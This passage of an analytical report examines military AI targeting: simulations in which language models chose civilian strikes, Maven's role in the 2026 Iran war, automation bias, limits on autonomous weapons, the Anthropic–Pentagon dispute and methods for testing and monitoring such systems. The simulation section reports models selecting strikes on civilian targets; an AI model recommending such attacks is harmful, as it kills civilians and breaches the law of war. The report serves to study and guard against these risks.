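Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. A commander who carried out a strike on a civilian target would breach the rule of distinction, while a strike on a dual-use target may be lawful but needs careful assessment.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 |
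| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 |

Drinkall measured moral risk by giving each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average from three real attacks on similar targets. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210. As the crisis went on, the average for the models' strikes rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Differences between regions were mostly small.

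In each simulation, six countries could make up to three choices on each of 14 turns, or 252 in total. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of that maximum, but two-thirds of its simulations included at least one such strike. A tool that rarely gives unlawful advice can still give it regularly if staff use it hundreds of times a day.

The results do not carry over well to real use. The models played governments instead of advising a commander, and half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. No human players faced the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better. Because the list also told the models what each target was, the experiment tested whether a model would attack a known refugee camp but not whether it could tell a herder from a fighter.

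Companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones, and armies may use specially adapted versions. Drinkall thinks some tendencies could survive because developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned. That is possible, but LLaMA-3.1 selected nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5, so one model's results may not apply to another. The lasting contribution is the method, which an army could use to test any model it intends to buy.

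### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-known American targeting aid is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google, the first contractor, left after more than 3,000 employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over. Maven now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence about enemy troops, identifies possible targets, and presents commanders with ways to strike them (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). The Pentagon made Maven a formal programme with long-term funding in March 2026 (Brian Hudson, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, 2026).

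Staff can ask Maven questions in ordinary language. In April 2026, Newsmax reported that Anthropic's Claude provided this feature, but that the arrangement was ending because Anthropic did not want its model used for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. The Pentagon was considering Google, xAI and OpenAI as replacements. The report establishes that a language model was part of the system, but not that the model proposed or ranked any particular target.

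Maven's broad role in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is clear. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. The Trump administration's count for the first month was 11,000 targets, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes.

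How well Maven performed is much less clear. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so he may have exaggerated. If his figures are accurate, one person working 12 hours a day would have had about five minutes per target.

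The attack on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, is the most serious case in which the press has blamed AI. Reported death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. O'Connor writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026. Outdated intelligence could have caused the strike with or without Maven, so it is too early to treat Minab as a proven case of automation bias.

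An earlier case is closer to the SEALs' situation. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that American staff had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

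If Barakat's account is right, Maven worked as designed, because it found a vehicle that was there. But it could not show the commander that the men inside were farm workers. Even an alarm for approaching people, which seems like one of the safest aids for a small team, can get someone killed just by detecting him if the team is nervous and has aircraft overhead.

Shabibi also found that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. But it does count against the assumption that AI automatically makes strikes more precise.

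### How review becomes a formality

A human check reduces errors only if the reviewer can catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly labels five of every 100 people it recommends as targets, and a reviewer working independently would catch four of those five. If the reviewer instead accepts the system's labels, all five errors get through, even though a person has approved every strike.

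Speed and volume make independent checking harder. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. But before the war, one of Maven's main attractions was that it needed fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where a team of 20 using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff had in the Iraq war. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, they would have less than ten minutes for each.

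These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because planners had probably prepared many targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time for review. Kahn and colleagues think similar reports that Israeli officers using Lavender had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

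The interface can have the same effect even when reviewers have plenty of time. If a screen shows a label, a score and an approval button, but the original video is several clicks away, approving a target is easier than checking it. If reviewers are asked for a written reason only when they reject a target, that discourages rejection. A reviewer who sees the label first may interpret an ambiguous video to fit it, as the staff in Kabul did when they saw the water containers.

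A more accurate system can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct recommendations has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. The system may still make fewer mistakes overall, but reviewers will catch a smaller share of them.

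Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it rather than from the technology itself. This is only partly convincing, because even a careful reviewer cannot correct an error that also appears in the records available to him, as may have happened at Minab. He needs a separate source, such as recent footage or someone who knows the area.

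### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

The best-supported way to reduce overreliance is to make people check the evidence for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found this more effective than other design changes. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice if the software made them decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Participants liked these designs less than ones that showed the advice with an explanation, so an army short of time might be tempted to drop these steps.

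Deciding first is not enough. Holbrook's participants decided first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, probably because they could not look again. In a useful design, the reviewer would therefore make an independent judgement and then receive new evidence along with the machine's label. Explanations are less reliable. According to the 2025 review, simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

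Telling users how well a system has performed in tests may also help. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the researchers had randomised both the description and whether the advice was correct, so the two were unrelated. Trusting such a description is sensible only if it is accurate. For a real system, users would need error rates from places and people similar to those they are dealing with.

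Training is a plausible remedy but less well tested. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it along with better design and procedures, based on case studies of Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence. Case studies can show how people came to rely too much on a system, but not how many errors a particular training course would prevent.

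For moral decisions, Tossell and colleagues suggest showing competing considerations at the same time. The cadets in their experiment heard one recommendation after another, and many followed whichever came last. An aid for the SEALs could have shown the danger to the team and the duties to the herders on the same screen. Showing both at once seems sensible, but the experiment did not compare it with giving advice in sequence.

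Checking results after a strike is the only way to find out whether these measures work in the field. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures can make such errors faster. He also said that armed forces rarely ask developers for features that help protect civilians.

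The Pentagon opened a second review of the Barisha attack after NPR investigated it, but never released the results. If Pentagon records still list the vehicle as a legitimate target, engineers who use those records to evaluate Maven will count the detection as a success.

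## Setting limits and checking that a system keeps them

Commanders and states can reduce the harm from a wrong label by restricting what a system may do with it. They can bar the system from attacking people, keep it away from civilians, or limit the area, time and number of its attacks. They can also require a person's approval, or make the system report instead of attacking when the label is uncertain. Each of these limits has a military disadvantage.

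### Five limits on Sawtalo Sar

A weapon that may not target people can still attack objects such as radars, tanks and incoming rockets. On Sawtalo Sar this limit would have protected the herders, but also Ahmad Shah's men, who fought on foot. It would leave the weapon useful against an army with vehicles but nearly useless against a militia. A rule that only excluded people would also have let a machine attack the white Corolla in Kabul and the vehicle at Barisha, because both were objects. The ICRC therefore suggests limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which includes a tank but not a family car.

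A commander could instead use the weapon only where there are no civilians. That would have ruled out the mountain, because the team landed within a mile of a populated area and herders used the slopes. The spot may have looked empty at midnight, but three people and about 100 goats had reached it by noon the next day. At sea, this limit often does little to restrict the weapon's use. In an irregular conflict, it rules out most of the places where the fighting happens, and the enemy can avoid the weapon by staying near a village.

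Limits on area, duration and the number of attacks reduce how many civilians a weapon encounters, but do not make it any better at recognising them. Suppose 12 civilians cross a weapon's zone each day, evenly spread over 24 hours, and it wrongly attacks 1% of them. If it runs all day, it will make a wrongful attack about once every eight days. If it runs for one hour at a time, it will make one in about 200 activations. Real herders do not arrive evenly through the day, and a weapon guarding the SEALs for the hour around noon would probably have encountered all three herders. A cap of one attack would have stopped it after its first mistake, but also after its first attack on Shah's men.

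Human approval requires a working link between the weapon and a person who can examine the evidence. Murphy could have approved or refused an attack by a weapon a few metres away, but an officer at headquarters could not have, because the team's calls did not get through. The rule must also specify what the weapon does if the link fails. If it holds fire, the enemy can disable it by jamming the signal, but if it can still fire, the rule does not guarantee human approval.

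The most useful limit for the SEALs would have been a rule that the system report, rather than attack, when in doubt. A sensor on the slope would have alerted them that people and animals were coming, and they might have moved. The drawback would have come later, because Shah's men may have looked like any other armed men in the valley until they opened fire. A machine can risk letting the enemy shoot first, but the soldiers it is guarding may not survive that. An enemy who learned of the rule could also approach behind a herd of goats. And someone has to define "doubt" before the mission and prevent staff from lowering the cut-off when they run short of targets.

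Commanders can combine limits. For example, guns that shoot down rockets aimed at a base attack only objects, over a small area, while an operator watches. These guns are among the least disputed weapons with autonomous functions, but nothing about them would apply in a valley where the targets are people.

### What the Pentagon requires

US Directive 3000.09 does not impose any of these limits on all autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official presenting the new text, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not require a person to approve each attack. It mainly requires the people who order or launch attacks to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment". ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) describes this as the directive's continuing aim. The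 directive sets no fixed level, so a commander could regard careful planning before launch as enough.

Its firmer requirements cover how the weapon works and who approves it. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's summary in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the weapon must function as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow someone to stop it and resist enemy manipulation. If it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator.

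Three senior officials have to approve a covered system before formal development, and three have to approve it again before troops receive it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers the reporting of such waivers. Supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against incoming objects are exempt from the senior review, but weapons that select people are not. The directive therefore makes weapons that target people harder to build but does not forbid them.

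Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, finds that this policy explains how to get permission to develop a weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when to use one. He proposes that the military train and certify the staff who plan missions with these weapons, make them complete a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and investigate when a weapon hits something it should not have. He argues that people always control these weapons because they design them and decide when and where to use them.

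That is true of the mission as a whole and is a good reason to take planning seriously. But nobody who planned Red Wings knew that three herders would appear at noon. Planners can rule out a valley or an hour of the day, but they cannot judge a person who walks into the weapon's view after planning ends.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured a more modest update of the definitions.

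The 90 days ended in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon's organisation is changing faster than its policy. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered staff to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and to design a buying process built on "rapid testing and fielding", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

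### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the protocol, but the Pentagon has had its own policy of reviewing weapons since 1974. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether the weapon breaks the general rules against indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering.

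A reviewer can judge a rifle by its design because a soldier will choose the target. An autonomous weapon chooses targets itself, so the reviewer also needs its error rates in the places where the army plans to use it. The reviewer might approve a weapon for use against warships but not for use in the Shuryek valley. The approval should state that restriction, because otherwise a commander may assume the weapon is lawful to use anywhere.

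A software update can change how a classifier treats a man with a staff even though the weapon looks the same, which makes it harder to say what the reviewer has approved. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that systems that keep learning during use almost certainly cannot pass the testing that armies require, because their behaviour may change after the test. An army can avoid this problem by freezing the software before the review and reviewing each significant update as a new weapon, but this delays improvements, including ones that would protect civilians.

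No international body inspects Article 36 reviews, and states do not have to publish them. Reviewers also face pressure to work quickly. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth said lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a device that jams or shoots down drones, but it would be far too short for a weapon that selects people as targets, unless testers had already gathered the evidence.

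### The Red Cross proposal and the United Nations draft

The ICRC's proposed treaty would turn several of the five limits into law. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow others only where there are no civilians and a person can step in. Under these rules, no state could have used an autonomous weapon against Shah's militia.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been writing a draft known as the rolling text. The 2025 version called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to achieve this. Unlike the ICRC's proposal, it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

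In 2026 the group agreed on a definition that, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by their human operator. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad because it can include weapons built to hit only objects, which may still kill people, for example when debris falls on a village. Such a broad definition is a problem for a ban but useful for milder rules, since the villagers need protection from the debris whatever the weapon was aimed at.

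### The review conference of November 2026

At the review conference that ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, the convention's parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

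Sources differ on who prevented a stronger result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises The Guardian, blames Russia. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Both can be right, because the convention works by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

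| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed negotiating a binding treaty, within one year |
| Russia | Opposed the negotiating mandate |
| United States and Israel | Opposed the proposed approach |
| China | Has supported a ban on using a narrowly defined class of weapons |
| United Kingdom | Argued in earlier talks that existing law was enough |
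| India | Voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023 |

Although China's position sounds close to a ban, it would constrain almost nobody because it covers only weapons that few armies would want. In 2018 China described these as weapons that can learn by themselves and that nobody can stop once they have started. Britain once used a similarly narrow definition. Lundgren and Wood point out that its defence ministry used to define autonomous systems as able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

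The ICRC counts 163 states that backed a General Assembly committee's October 2026 resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and Reuters counts about 100 that wanted binding rules soon. But under the new mandate, the experts are to work by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty in November can also block a strong text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as other states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin without them too.

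### Whether a supplier can set the limit

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its model Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes the company's reason for the second objection, that current models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons".

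After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a California court overturned one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one.

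The D.C. Circuit majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result (Steptoe 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). The dissenting judge thought the law required a malicious motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

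The Pentagon has a fair point that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its army fights. A commander also needs to know before a mission what the software will refuse to do. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often its product fails. Seventeen former national security officials also told the court that no company can keep its safety commitments if the Pentagon can impose such a designation over any safeguard it dislikes. A supplier's limit binds only buyers of that product, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed terms with eight other technology companies for its classified systems. A limit meant to hold for every weapon has to come from a law, a treaty or the army's own orders.

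### Building a test from ambiguous encounters

Whoever sets the limit, a reviewer needs to check whether the system keeps it in cases where people would hesitate. A useful method is to write two or more versions of a case that differ in only one fact. If the system's answer changes when a legally relevant fact changes, but not when only a man's clothes change, the reviewer has some evidence that the system is using the right information.

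Suppose the first case is a man on a ridge holding a radio and looking toward a patrol. The reviewer could vary it like this.

| What changes | May the patrol attack him? | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Keep watching and report |
| He wears a different coat and has a beard | No | The same as before |
| He tells his brother that he has seen soldiers | No | Keep watching and report |
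| He guides fighters to the patrol for an attack | Yes, while he does so | Report and ask for a decision |
| He does so, then drops the radio and surrenders | No | Do not attack, and report the surrender |
| He speaks a dialect the software translates badly | Not on this evidence | Wait, or ask for an interpreter |

The test has to include cases like the last one, where the right answer is to wait or ask. If every case offers only "attack" or "hold fire", a developer may train the system to guess. The reviewer should also treat as separate questions whether an attack would be lawful and what the system would do, because a system can recognise a lawful target and still leave the decision to a person.

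Military lawyers and people who know the area should label the cases, each working alone at first and writing down their reasons. The lawyers can say whether passing on a certain message counts as direct participation in hostilities. A herder from the valley can say whether men there usually carry radios and what they talk about on them. When the labelers disagree, the reviewer should record the disagreement instead of replacing it with a majority vote.

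When experts disagree, the right response depends on why. If lawyers disagree because one follows the ICRC and another follows the Pentagon's manual, the army has to choose a rule and tell the developer. If local experts disagree about what a man is doing, the evidence is ambiguous, and a system whose default is "do not attack, report" should report. If it confidently recommends an attack instead, that is a failure, even if half of the experts would have agreed.

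Scoring by pair keeps a program from doing well by giving the same answer every time. In a test of 100 pairs, where an attack would be lawful in one case and unlawful in the other, a program that always answers "unlawful" gets half of the 200 cases right but none of the pairs. A program that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs right. The reviewer should also count how often the system asks for help. If it meets 200 people a day and asks for help with 60 of them, at five minutes each, someone will spend five hours a day answering and will probably become careless.

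### How many clean trials are enough

A few hundred well-made cases can expose faults, but they cannot show that wrongful attacks are rare. If the true chance of a wrongful attack is *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

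| Trials without a wrongful attack | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Only trials in which an attack would be wrongful count toward *n*. If half of 3,000 trials involve lawful targets, the remaining 1,500 support a bound of only 0.2%. A single wrongful attack raises the number of such trials needed for the 0.1% bound from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

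Even an error rate of 0.1% may be too high. If 20 weapons each meet 50 civilians a day, that rate would mean an average of one wrongful attack per day across 1,000 encounters. To expect no more than one every 100 days, an army would need a rate of 0.001%, and about 300,000 trials without an error to demonstrate it. Limits on area and duration reduce the number of encounters, which is far easier than proving such a low error rate.

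The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers film 30 scenes and make 100 versions of each by changing the light and the camera angle, for a total of 3,000 trials. A system that handles one version of a scene correctly will probably handle most of the others correctly too. If the correlation between results for versions of the same scene is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly 3,000 / (1 + 99*ρ*). With *ρ* at 0.1, it is about 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If all the versions of a scene always succeed or fail together, the effective number is 30 and the bound is about 10%.

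### Why realistic trials are scarce

The trials must also resemble the encounters in which the weapon will be used. Directive 3000.09, as quoted by Deveraux, requires weapons to work in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An army can hire actors to play villagers on a training range, but the actors know that nobody will shoot them. They also may not know how a man in the Shuryek valley carries wood or reacts to the sound of a drone. If a test team could stage four good encounters a day, staging 3,000 would take 750 days.

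Computer simulations are much cheaper, and testers can run millions. They are good for testing whether a weapon stays within a mapped boundary or stops when its time is up, because the simulation can represent those facts exactly. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can recognise civilians, since simulated villagers do only what the programmers thought of, and the programmers may not have thought of a girl who carries cut grass in her headscarf.

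Recordings from real operations avoid this problem, but their labels are often uncertain, and they come from places where forces already had drones. They also cannot show what a person would have done if the system had called out to him or moved closer.

The 3/*n* bound applies to future encounters only if they come from the same mix as the trials, and enemies can change that mix. Once militiamen learn that a system spares people with goats, more of them will bring goats, and staff will be tempted to change the software in response. That change might endanger real herders, who were safe in the original 3,000 trials. Testers would have to repeat at least some of the trials, and they may never catch up if the developer updates the software every month.

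### Monitoring and investigation after deployment

An army can test the software realistically without risking lives by running it in shadow mode, with no connection to a weapon and no influence on the soldiers. The software records whom it would have attacked while a patrol goes about its normal work, and investigators later try to establish who those people were. They should also check a random sample of the people it cleared, to look for fighters it missed. The method is slow, and investigators may not be able to visit a hostile village, but it is the closest an army can come to testing the system on the people who live where it would be used.

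Once the weapon is live, monitoring can detect that the error rate is higher than the tests suggested, but only after civilians have been killed. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, five times the bound from 3,000 trials without an error. Over about 600 encounters with civilians, there would be a 95% chance of at least one wrongful attack, and the expected number would be three. If investigators discover only one wrongful attack in five, they will probably need several times as many encounters to detect the problem.

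A commander should therefore decide before deployment what will trigger a halt. If a weapon was cleared at a rate of 0.1% wrongful attacks per encounter, one wrongful attack in the first 100 encounters would be reason enough to stop, since the chance of that would be less than 10% if the true rate were that low. The trigger should be set in advance because, after a mistake, staff who depend on the weapon have a motive to call it a freak event.

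Current practice falls short of this. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps staff apply the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 projects cannot represent more than 300. But a project without a monitoring plan may also fail to record the data that monitoring needs.

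Deveraux suggests a shared database of mishaps, like the one the American military uses for aviation safety, so that units can learn from each other's mistakes. It would need to include near misses, such as an attack that a person cancelled at the last moment, because these are more common than deaths and reveal the same faults. Investigators also need evidence from outside the targeting system, including interviews with relatives and neighbours. After the 2011 attack in Kunar, a record based only on what the soldiers saw would have described four girls cutting grass on a ridge as four people digging.
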